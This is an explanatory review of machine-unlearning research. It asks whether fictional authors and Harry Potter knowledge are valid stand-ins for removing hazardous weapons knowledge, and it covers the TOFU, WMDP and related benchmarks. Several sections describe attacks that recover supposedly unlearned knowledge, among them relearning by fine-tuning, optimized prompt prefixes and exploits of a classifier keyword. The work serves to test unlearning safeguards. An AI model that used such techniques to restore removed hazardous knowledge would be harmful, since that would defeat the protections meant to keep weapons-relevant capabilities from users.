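# Fictional and copyrighted knowledge as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research

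## Unlearning, and why it is tested on harmless knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. European and Californian rules let people ask companies to delete their data, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the early work to the need to remove particular training examples from deployed systems. Copyright and, more recently, safety gave researchers further reasons to pursue it. A language model (the kind of AI that runs a chatbot) with no useful knowledge of pathogens or of attacks on power grids can't provide any, even to a user who gets past its refusals.

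Hazardous knowledge here means knowledge that could materially help someone build weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Many unlearning experiments remove harmless knowledge as a stand-in for it, such as the lives of invented authors or the plots of the Harry Potter books. Researchers disagree about how far success with a stand-in carries over to hazardous knowledge, and much of the disagreement is about how language models store knowledge.

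### What a language model learns, and when

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, its main training, it makes these predictions across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The model learns facts as a by-product, because they improve its predictions. For example, learning who wrote *Emma* helps it predict the author's name in a sentence about the novel. It also learns private details about real people, a problem that *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix.

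*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes how a model recalls a memorized fact. At each position the model turns the preceding text into a representation, a long list of numbers, and its last stage predicts the next token from that list. A model has memorized that somebody's father was a florist if its representation of "the father was a" leads it to predict "florist". In the paper's simplified example, the original model correctly predicts all nine tokens of an answer about a fictitious author's parents. After unlearning, it misses "florist", "game" and "developer" but still predicts words like "was" and "a", which are common enough to guess. Only three of the nine tokens carried the facts, so a method that targets all nine equally also targets ordinary English.

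Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a smaller set of chosen texts. Developers mostly use it to shape behaviour, for example to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. After surveying the evidence on what fine-tuning changes inside a model, scasper (2023) concluded in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning resembles "a thin wrapper" around that knowledge. This is a problem for unlearning, because most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

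Fine-tuning can also add facts. Experimenters write new facts, fine-tune a model on them, and then try to remove them. Knowledge added this way is called injected knowledge, as opposed to the pretrained knowledge a model acquires in its main training. Hazardous knowledge in a real model is normally pretrained.

### Forget sets and retain sets

An unlearning experiment needs two collections of text or questions. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep. In the textbook version, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows, the two sets together make up all the training data. Success can then be defined as behaving like a retain-only reference model, one trained from scratch without the forget set. The comparison has to cover both sets, because a model that answers every question with "I don't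 know" has in a sense forgotten perfectly but is useless.

The definition is hard to apply to large language models. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outsiders rarely have access to the training data. They settle for a looser goal, that the model should no longer remember the forget set but preserve everything else.

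For hazardous knowledge, both the forget set and the retain set are approximate. Nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned something useful to a weapon-maker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public set of test questions on weapons-related knowledge, used relevant biology papers as its forget set for biosecurity and general encyclopedia text as its retain set. Retain data of this kind is a sample of general text, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes it, rather than everything outside the forget set. A lot of biology is in neither set. How removing the hazardous knowledge affects this other biology depends on the method and on their entanglement, which is the degree to which the two share facts, concepts or internal structure in the model.

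### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is the oldest of the methods in common use, and Jang and colleagues are the usual citation for it. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that the updates stay about as strong for examples the model has already forgotten, so the weights keep changing. In their experiments, forgetting improved briefly, then general ability dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by training normally on the retain set at the same time.

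Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. It borrows from preference training, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to favour the one they liked. NPO drops the liked answer and keeps only the disliked one, which here is the answer to forget. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

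where the fraction compares the probability that the updated model gives to answer $y$ with the probability that the original model gave it, the average runs over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a setting that the experimenter picks. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, and the weight shrinks as forgetting proceeds. With $\beta=1$ it starts at 1 and is down to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less probable than it was. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore stop pulling it about. Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when asking a model to forget half of its training data, at a point when earlier methods struggled with a tenth. They got them on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, which is to say on a stand-in.

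RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out of the WMDP project and leaves the model's answers alone. It works on the representations inside. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the loss has two parts:

$$\left\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\right\|^2+\beta\left\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the updated model's representation at a chosen layer and $h_0$ is the original model's. The left-hand term pulls the representation of every forget-set text $x_f$ towards one fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The right-hand term keeps the representations of retain-set texts $x_r$ where they were, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in NPO) sets its weight. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with their fictitious author. If the text about the florist father and the text about the game-developer mother both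 end up at the same random point, the model's later layers cannot distinguish the parents, so the model must give the same answer about both or none at all.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

The plainest reason for testing unlearning on harmless knowledge is that a complete test set of weapons knowledge would itself be a weapons manual. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the really dangerous material and left out the material itself. Experts flagged any question that looked sensitive, two more experts checked each of the biology and chemistry questions, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export-control rules. The team removed 122 biology questions during this screening and kept them private. Writing the benchmark cost more than $200,000. The published questions are still a proxy for hazardous knowledge, though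 a much closer one than the contents of a novel.

Stand-ins also give exact ground truth. A researcher who invents an author knows every fact the model could have learned about that author and where it learned them. Training a retain-only reference model then takes only a second round of fine-tuning with the author left out. Nothing comparable exists for knowledge of virology acquired in pretraining. Shkabrii and colleagues, in a November 2026 paper that still uses both TOFU and WMDP, compare against a retrained model on some of their benchmarks. On WMDP, their target is random guessing, which is 25% on four-choice questions. This is a rougher standard, because a model that had never read about weapons might well beat 25% on general biology alone.

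Cost is another reason to test unlearning on harmless knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even fine-tuning can exceed the computing budget of many academic institutes. Unlearning results also depend heavily on settings such as $\beta$, so a fair comparison of methods takes many runs, which are affordable with a small model and two hundred short biographies.

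These are good reasons for using stand-ins, but they are not evidence that an unlearning method that works on a stand-in will also work on virology.

### The 2023 exchange

An early version of the dispute appeared in the comments on scasper's post of 5 December 2023, where the AI safety researcher Gabriel Mukobi, posting as Gabe M, asked whether fictional knowledge would make a good target for unlearning benchmarks. He cited *Who's Harry Potter?*, a paper on an attempt to make a model forget the series, and said he had seen others try Pokémon. He reasoned that fictional worlds are internally consistent and have boundaries with the rest of the training text. Many other kinds of knowledge depend on general physics, so physics may be hard to remove cleanly. He had at first been sceptical, since some dangerous capabilities seem harder to separate than a novel. But he thought it possible that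 bioweapons knowledge is "a pretty small cluster" that can be cleanly separated from the rest of expert biology.

He went on to sketch a scale of targets:

- a single isolated fact, such as a famous person's birthplace, with almost no bearing on anything else
- a small cluster of related facts, such as the plot and characters of "The Tell-Tale Heart"
- a large but contained universe, such as everything about Pokémon
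- in a separate set of tests, facts that interact with other knowledge, such as the result of a unique experiment that inspires other scientific theories or that one could infer from them

scasper replied that what Gabe M had described as a feature "might also be a bug". Unlearning that makes anyone safer would probably have to deal with subjects of expertise such as biotech. If a method removes biotech and takes mathematics and physics with it, a benchmark ought to register the loss, and a target with nothing attached to it never will. He suggested a grid: take a number of textbooks and the matching school exams, unlearn one textbook at a time, and see how the model does on every exam. A good method would lower the score on the matching exam and leave the others alone.

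Gabe M liked the grid and proposed building it from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. His draft score multiplied the strength of forgetting by the share of other knowledge retained, so that thorough forgetting of biology could not easily make up for damage to chemistry. He also wanted to give the method only some of the questions in the target subject and test it on the rest. Developers will not have a full list of the dangerous facts in a model, so a useful method has to remove facts it was not given. A benchmark of invented biographies that supplies every fact in advance does not test this.

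He conceded only a little on the main point. He argued that the harmful part of biotech is a small subset of the field, and he was "somewhat optimistic" that it is self-contained enough to remove. He added that this depends on how much general knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Another commenter, aog, had argued that if hazardous knowledge sat in identifiable documents, developers could simply leave those documents out of the training data. The harder case is a model that learns to advise on biological weapons from ordinary textbooks, each of them innocuous. There may then be no cluster of knowledge to remove. Barez and colleagues later took much the same view, warning that a model could rebuild a removed capability by recombining benign knowledge it had kept. Their ranking of difficulty resembles Gabe M's scale, running from single training examples,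 through knowledge spread over many texts, to capabilities that no particular text accounts for.

Nobody in the thread had data, and both sides could be right about different things. A specific protocol for modifying a virus may be a small cluster, but the laboratory skill to carry it out surely is not. Mukobi later co-authored *The WMDP Benchmark*, which covers real biology and cybersecurity.

### Two ways a stand-in could mislead

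The exchange was mostly about collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the experimenter meant to keep. A stand-in could also mislead researchers about how hard it is to make forgetting last. These problems need separate evidence because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. scasper's post lists two separate requirements for a model that has unlearned bioterrorism. It should still pass a school biology exam, and it should stay ignorant of bioterrorism after someone fine-tunes it on a little dual-use biology. Barez and colleagues also separate the two problems, judging that RMU-type methods preserve general performance well but do not withstand adversarial fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to standard RMU pushing mostly along the dominant directions of the model's representations, where further training can easily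 reverse the change.

Checking whether forgetting lasts takes a different experiment from checking for damage. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a recovery test that he and Aghyad Deeb devised. They take a set of independent facts that the model should have lost, fine-tune the model on some of them, and measure whether its accuracy rises on the others. Because the facts are independent, the model can't infer the rest from the ones it is taught, so a rise means that the rest were still in the weights.

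A fictional target could make an unlearning method look better than it is. Collateral damage may look small because little else in the model depends on an invented author. Forgetting may look durable because the experimenters injected the facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, which might leave them easier to erase than facts from pretraining. It may also look durable because the model cannot infer the erased facts, such as the author's father being a florist, from its other knowledge. With hazardous knowledge it might be able to, since a good deal of ordinary microbiology may bear on how to grow a pathogen.

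## The case for invented people as test targets

Invented people give an experimenter more control than any other test target, though they don't much resemble hazardous knowledge. The standard example is *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created 200 fictitious authors for a model to learn and then forget. According to *K-Bench* (2026), TOFU is one of three benchmarks that dominate the evaluation of unlearning, along with WMDP and MUSE, which uses news articles and books.

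Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with privacy in mind, not to imitate weapons knowledge. Their main example is a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a language model to forget them. Such a person appears only a few times in the training data, so the researchers were optimistic that a model could forget the person without losing much else. The argument for using TOFU in safety research is that a method should pass an easy, well-measured test before anyone trusts it with a hard one.

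### Two hundred authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from details specified in the prompt. In a trial run of 50 authors without detailed instructions, GPT-4 had given most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980, similar upbringings, and books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the titles. The final prompt therefore fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and supplied words for book titles, taken from a list of real books. GPT-4 then wrote 20 questions and answers per author, 4,000 pairs in all. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction.

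The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then applies an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). In the original experiments, five passes through the data raised the ROUGE-L recall of Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized open model, from 0.36 to 0.98. This score measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in order. The model presumably scored as high as 0.36 before fine-tuning because the answers repeat so much of the questions.

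Shkabrii and colleagues point out that the forgotten and retained authors are built from the same list of attributes. To succeed, a method has to tell one invented author from another rather than suppress everything that resembles an author's biography.

Training the retain-only reference model takes very little compute, because it only repeats the five passes without the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared toolkit for the field, report that experiments on their smallest TOFU model take 15 minutes. They also published trained reference models, so *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) could compare its results with a retain-only model without training one.

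### Measuring forgetting against the reference model

It isn't enough to ask the unlearned model about Carmen Montenegro and look for the right answer. The model may refuse while still holding the fact, or it may answer wrongly although the right answer remains nearly as probable. Maini and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. For each question $q$ they take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer, so that memory of the exact training sentence doesn't inflate the result, and five wrong answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ in the same form. The truth ratio is

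$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token. Without it, long answers would always look improbable.

Suppose that before unlearning, a model gives the correct paraphrase, with historical fiction as the genre, a per-token probability of 0.6. Versions with romance and four other genres get 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, an average of 0.10. The truth ratio is 0.10/0.6, or about 0.17, so the correct answer is clearly more probable than the wrong ones. If unlearning lowers the correct paraphrase to 0.2 and the wrong answers now average 0.2 as well, the ratio is 1 and the model has no preference. If the correct paraphrase instead falls to 0.02 while the wrong answers average 0.2, the ratio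 is 10. The right answer is then much less probable than the wrong ones, a sign that the model retains some information about the fact.

The right target for the truth ratio is whatever the retain-only reference model produces. This may differ from 1, because a model that knows nothing about an author may still assign some genres higher probability than others. Forget quality expresses the comparison between the unlearned model and the reference model as one number. The experimenter computes the truth ratio of every forget-set question under both models, then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test's statistic $D$ is the largest difference, over all values $r$, between the shares of ratios at or below $r$ in the two sets.

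The forget-quality score is the p-value of this test, the probability of a difference at least as large as $D$ if both collections came from the same distribution. A high p-value is good because it means the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the authors. Maini and colleagues tried the score on models whose training history they knew. Two reference models, one trained without 10% of the authors and the other without 5%, scored 0.87 when compared with each other. A model trained on every author, with no unlearning, scored about $10^{-19}$ against the reference model for the 10% task.

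The score depends heavily on the number of questions. With $n$ questions per model, the p-value is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$. A difference of $D = 0.2$ gives a p-value of about 0.4 on the 40 questions of the 1% task, which passes easily. On the 400 questions of the 10% task, the same difference gives about 0.0000002. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls the score "highly sensitive" and puts it in an appendix, because scores were often too low to compare methods clearly.

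Forget quality is not enough on its own, because a model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities and so appear to have forgotten. Maini and colleagues therefore also report model utility, the harmonic mean of three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions, about retained authors, real authors and world facts. This mean falls close to zero if any one of its nine components does.

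None of the four simple methods tested did well on both utility and forget quality. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, its utility looked stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. With larger forget sets, the runs that reached high forget quality left the model unusable. One unlearned model answered a question about a novelist's plans with a phrase that ended "running running running". Later methods have come closer. In a comparison by Dorna and colleagues, SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, got an overall score of 0.53, against 0.58 for the retain-only reference model and 0.009 for gradient difference. Other ways of combining the measures gave quite different rankings, but the test is useful for screening because it can expose failures as large as that of gradient difference.

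### Damage to the neighbours

TOFU's own results suggest that a model's knowledge of invented people is not isolated from everything else it knows. Maini and colleagues tracked Llama-2-7B while using gradient difference to unlearn 5% of the invented authors. Scores on the retained invented authors fell sharply along with scores on the forgotten ones. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on world facts hardly changed. The researchers take this ordering as a sign of entanglement, and say that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

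Defenders of stand-ins can fairly cite TOFU in response to a worry scasper raised in the 2023 exchange, that a target unconnected to other knowledge would never reveal collateral damage. TOFU's targets do have related knowledge around them, and the benchmark measures what happens to it.

The invented authors are unusual neighbours, though, because one author's birthplace has no bearing on another's. They share a style of question, a list of attributes and a round of fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the damage. The real authors and world facts are further from the target in subject, but the model also learned them in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Harm can evidently spread from fiction, but it may not spread the way it would from virology to vaccine research, which share biological mechanisms.

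Maini and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. TOFU tests whether a model can forget everything about a person, but not whether it can forget a single fact or one kind of behaviour. It provides exact forget and retain sets, although finding either is a large part of the work in practice. It also covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, which they call a limitation by design, since it lets the experimenter control how often each fact appears in training and makes the reference model practical to train. If injected facts are easier to remove than pretrained ones, a good TOFU score will overstate how well a method removes pretrained knowledge.

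### Experiments that need invented facts

A model can learn about TOFU's fictional authors only from TOFU. Experimenters can therefore train some models that certainly have the facts and others that certainly lack them, and use both to test measures of forgetting. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 of each and tested how well 12 such measures told them apart. A version of the truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

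The truth ratio did worse on another check. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set and gave the same training to a reference model that had never seen those facts. If a measure is sound, a model that passes it should relearn the facts no faster than the reference model learns them. The truth ratio scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 is ideal, so many models that passed it relearned the facts faster than they should have. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the experimenter must supply before the model completes the rest.

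In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also chose where in a model the facts would be stored. They wanted to know whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold a fact or merely block the model from expressing it. For real knowledge, nobody knows which weights those are, and researchers can check techniques for finding them only against each other.

Boglioni and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding in advance where the model would store the knowledge. They divided 1,200 synthetic people, each with details such as an email address and a driver's licence number, into six groups. They drew on most of the model's weights and assigned each group a random 5% of them, with no overlap between groups. They then continued pretraining two models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on a mixture of general text and text about these people. General text could change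 any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three contained the people to retain.

A well-targeted method would mainly change the weights of the groups to be forgotten. The targeting score is the probability that a random weight from those groups shows a stronger trace of the method than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, even though it removed the addresses from the model's answers very effectively. Two methods that try to locate a fact before editing it did no better than SimNPO. Plain gradient difference scored 0.915, but Boglioni and colleagues had given it the correct weights and barred it from changing any others.

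In a more informative test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models a little further on details of other synthetic people, then prompted them 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people. Gradient difference, when given the correct weights, leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and the two methods that try to locate facts leaked a large part of the forget set. Targeting the right weights may therefore make forgetting last, but the evidence is mixed, because SimNPO held up equally well on phone and licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training may not confine a memory to a few weights, in which case a method would have no small region to target.

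Some methods did badly when the forget set and the retain set covered the same type of information, so Boglioni and colleagues always used different types, such as email addresses to forget and birth cities to keep. Here too, facts with no logical connection seem to have been entangled because they had the same form.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 fictional actors and directors in five languages, with 20 facts each. It tests whether a method can make a model forget either whole people or single facts about people it should otherwise remember. The paper's reference model shows why refusal is a poor imitation of ignorance. When asked for the birth date of a forgotten actress, it gives a plausible wrong date, whereas a model trained to refuse replies that it isn't well versed in the subject, which reveals that it was once trained on facts about her.

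### Questions that mix the forgotten and the retained

Every TOFU question concerns one author, who is in either the forget set or the retain set. In *Position*, a paper on the weakness of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that real users will ask about material from both sets at once. The objection applies to much of the field. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list, 82% tested methods on separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

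The test joins two TOFU questions. One half asks for an author born in Astana in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, in the forget set), and the other asks for an author born in Accra in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, in the retain set). A model retrained without Abilov makes something up about him and names Ampomah correctly. Unlearned models did not do both. A model unlearned with preference optimization, which trains it to say that it doesn't know, refused the whole question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts them on their way into the model, let the question through, and the model named both authors.

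Across many such pairs, both methods more often made the model refuse everything. Their answers about retained authors were much worse than when Thaker and colleagues asked the same questions alone. Gradient ascent's answers changed less, although they were poorer to begin with. The usual TOFU scores would not have shown this advantage.

Thaker and colleagues also wrote a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It searches each question and answer for the full name of an author the model is meant to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked every forget-set question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, and it blocked no retained questions. A filter like this would not carry over to hazardous knowledge, which has no full name to search for.

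Defenders can partly reply that forget quality was designed to catch this kind of trick. The retain-only reference model does not respond with an apology, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal fails TOFU's own standard. The filter succeeds only if a researcher reports refusals and correct answers but omits the comparison with the reference model.

Defenders of invented test targets can also point out that WMDP, which uses real biology, proved just as brittle. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions, which a model should still answer after unlearning, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The change should make no difference, and the original model generally did slightly better with it. After RMU, the change cut accuracy across MMLU by 28%. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to recognize the harmless questions by the word "college" in the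 line that introduced them, and it did worse than chance once Thaker and colleagues removed that line.

### Learning about people from other people

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), a group that includes three of TOFU's creators, report a more awkward result for the benchmark in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per invented author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on unseen questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person shouldn't help with facts about another.

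The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists TOFU's forget set as fully separable from its retain set, but not WMDP's. The names in TOFU are separable, but evidently not everything a model can learn from its questions is. Feng and colleagues attribute the effect to spurious correlations in the data. GPT-4's writing habits may make some answers guessable, or Phi-1.5 may just have become better at multiple-choice questions. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

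The original TOFU paper contains a hint of the same effect. A model with no TOFU training should resemble the retain-only reference model on the forgotten authors, since neither has seen them. Maini and colleagues treat the two as indistinguishable, but their p-values are 0.003 for the 10% task and 0.03 for the 5% task, both below the usual 0.05 threshold. In the 10% task, learning about 180 authors had apparently changed the model's answers about the other 20.

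Training on some TOFU facts might raise accuracy on others even in a model that had never seen them, which is a problem for recovery tests. Experimenters can correct for this by giving the retain-only reference model the same extra training and counting only the improvement beyond that model's. TOFU comes with a reference model, so this control takes little extra work. Experimenters can also draw the facts at random, as in a data set of random birthdays, which leaves far fewer patterns to learn.

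Feng and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in attacks on WMDP. Some attacks put an optimized string of characters before each question to draw out supposedly forgotten knowledge. The researchers optimized one such string on a model that had memorized the answers to WMDP's biology questions, then used it on the original model, which had not memorized them. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, so the string may have supplied information the model lacked. Tests on real biology therefore need a comparison with a model known to lack the facts as much as tests on fiction do, but that comparison is much harder to arrange.

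### How far the defence reaches

Thaker and colleagues still recommend more data like TOFU's. They suggest that researchers focus on unlearning facts learned in fine-tuning, where retraining is possible and gives an accurate baseline, and that benchmarks add new question formats and keep some questions hidden. Invented data is easy to improve in these ways because experimenters can always write more of it, including facts that are deliberately linked. Dorna and colleagues already test on paraphrased questions, although they accept that TOFU may not reflect how models learn and forget in practice.

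TOFU is easier than removing a whole subject in some ways, but it may be harder in one. Its facts are few and explicit, and the unlearning method receives all of them. However, the facts to forget have the same form as the facts to retain, which may make them harder to separate. RMU, which was designed for WMDP, kept a utility of only 0.61 on TOFU in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, against 0.99 for the reference model. A method that can't separate facts about two invented novelists might still remove a branch of virology cleanly, so a poor TOFU score is a reason for caution but not enough to reject a method.

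Thaker and colleagues would also use "unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training data. They would use "censorship" or "alignment" for suppressing a general topic, whichever texts the model learned it from. By that definition, TOFU tests unlearning, but much of the work on hazardous knowledge is a different task. TOFU is then a stronger benchmark for unlearning but a weaker stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

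## The case for Harry Potter as a test target

Experimenters have to train a model on facts about TOFU's invented authors before they can test whether those facts can be removed. Most language models already contain knowledge of Harry Potter from pretraining on the novels and the many articles and discussions about them, much as they acquire knowledge of virology from textbooks, papers and forum posts. The wizarding world is a large subject, but it has boundaries, since chemistry doesn't depend on the rules of Quidditch. A failed experiment harms nobody, and anyone who has read the books can check the result.

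Removing the books from a model also has a legal use. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimates. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. A developer facing a copyright claim would want a method that prevents this, even if it had no use for biosecurity.

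### Replacing Harry Potter with generic predictions

In the best-known attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the series from the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. They first considered gradient ascent, which makes the text of the books less probable, but saw two problems with it. First, if a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the last word would mostly make the model worse at introductions, because predicting a name there takes no knowledge of the novels. Second, after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely next word.

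Eldan and Russinovich needed a plausible alternative to train the model on. For every position in the books, they wanted the token that a model with no knowledge of the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they combined two techniques to approximate its predictions.

The first technique starts by training a copy of the model further on the novels, together with synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This reinforced model brings up Harry Potter with little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt refers to the books. Tokens that score higher in this model than in the original are therefore likely to be specific to Harry Potter.

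The second technique replaces distinctive names. GPT-4 extracted about 1,500 unusual terms from random passages and supplied a generic counterpart for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model then predicted each next token from the altered text, without the names that would have tied its predictions to the series.

The two sets of predictions combine in one formula:

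$$g(t)=b(t)-\alpha\max\bigl(0,\;r(t)-b(t)\bigr)$$

The formula works on logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each token $t$, $g(t)$ is the generic score, $b(t)$ is the original model's score on the altered text, and $r(t)$ is the reinforced model's score on the real text. The subtracted part is zero unless $r(t)$ is larger than $b(t)$, so the formula lowers the scores only of tokens whose scores rose with the extra training. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5.

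Suppose the prompt is "Harry Potter studies", in a passage about a school for wizards. When a generic name replaces Harry Potter, the original model scores "magic" at 5, "the" at 4.5 and "law" at 3. "Magic" still leads because of the surrounding passage. The reinforced model, given the real name, scores the three words at 8, 4 and 2. Only "magic" has gained, by 3 points, so the method subtracts five times that gain from its original score, leaving −10. The other two words keep their original scores, and "the" becomes the generic prediction.

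Finally, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model to make these generic predictions on the real text. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to practically zero within 120 updates, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

In Eldan and Russinovich's method, the model reads the original names and learns to continue with something generic, which weakens the link between Harry Potter and magic. Teaching it only to treat "Harry" as "Jon" would have left the whole plot intact under new names. The replacements could also teach the model to contradict itself. In a sentence like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the label for the second name would be "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeated appearances of a replaced term out of the training.

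### The 2023 results and their stated limits

Pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Eldan and Russinovich report that the fine-tuning that removed Harry Potter took about one GPU-hour. Afterwards, the model's output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" measured the model's familiarity with the books using 300 prompts based on their passages. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and graded the completions. A completion got full weight if it contained details unique to the books, and a fifth of that weight if it introduced typical themes, such as wizards, without a hint from the prompt. After unlearning, the familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6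 percentage points.

Both techniques were necessary. Subtracting the reinforced model's gains did not work on its own, and failed completely on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Replacing names worked better, but it lowered benchmark scores more at the same level of familiarity.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts. They judged that every leak was Wikipedia-level knowledge that didn't require having read the books. They acknowledged that their tests could miss knowledge a determined attacker would find, so they released the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

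Eldan and Russinovich were cautious about applying their technique to other subjects. They suspected that the many distinctive names in the Harry Potter books had helped, and pointed out that non-fiction has fewer of them. Non-fiction also often conveys "ideas, concepts, or cultural perspectives". They did not know whether their technique could remove those, and expected that it would need adapting. A textbook on fermentation, for example, has no invented names like "Hogwarts" to replace, and changing one of its technical terms would usually make the sentence false.

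Name replacement also applies to real people. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) illustrates this with the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The experimenter asks the original model for the birth year of a lesser-known person and uses the answer as the generic prediction for Wattenbach's. This extends the method to privacy, where the target has a name, but doesn't make it more applicable to a body of technical knowledge.

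### What others found in the released model

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough examination of the released model. Its co-authors include Stephen Casper, the scasper of the 2023 exchange. In their run of the familiarity test, the model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original Llama 2. This is a real reduction, though smaller than the 98% in the original paper. The model also did well in some harder tests. It was still less familiar with the books than the original when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian, and it scored lower than an ordinary Llama 2 told to pretend ignorance.

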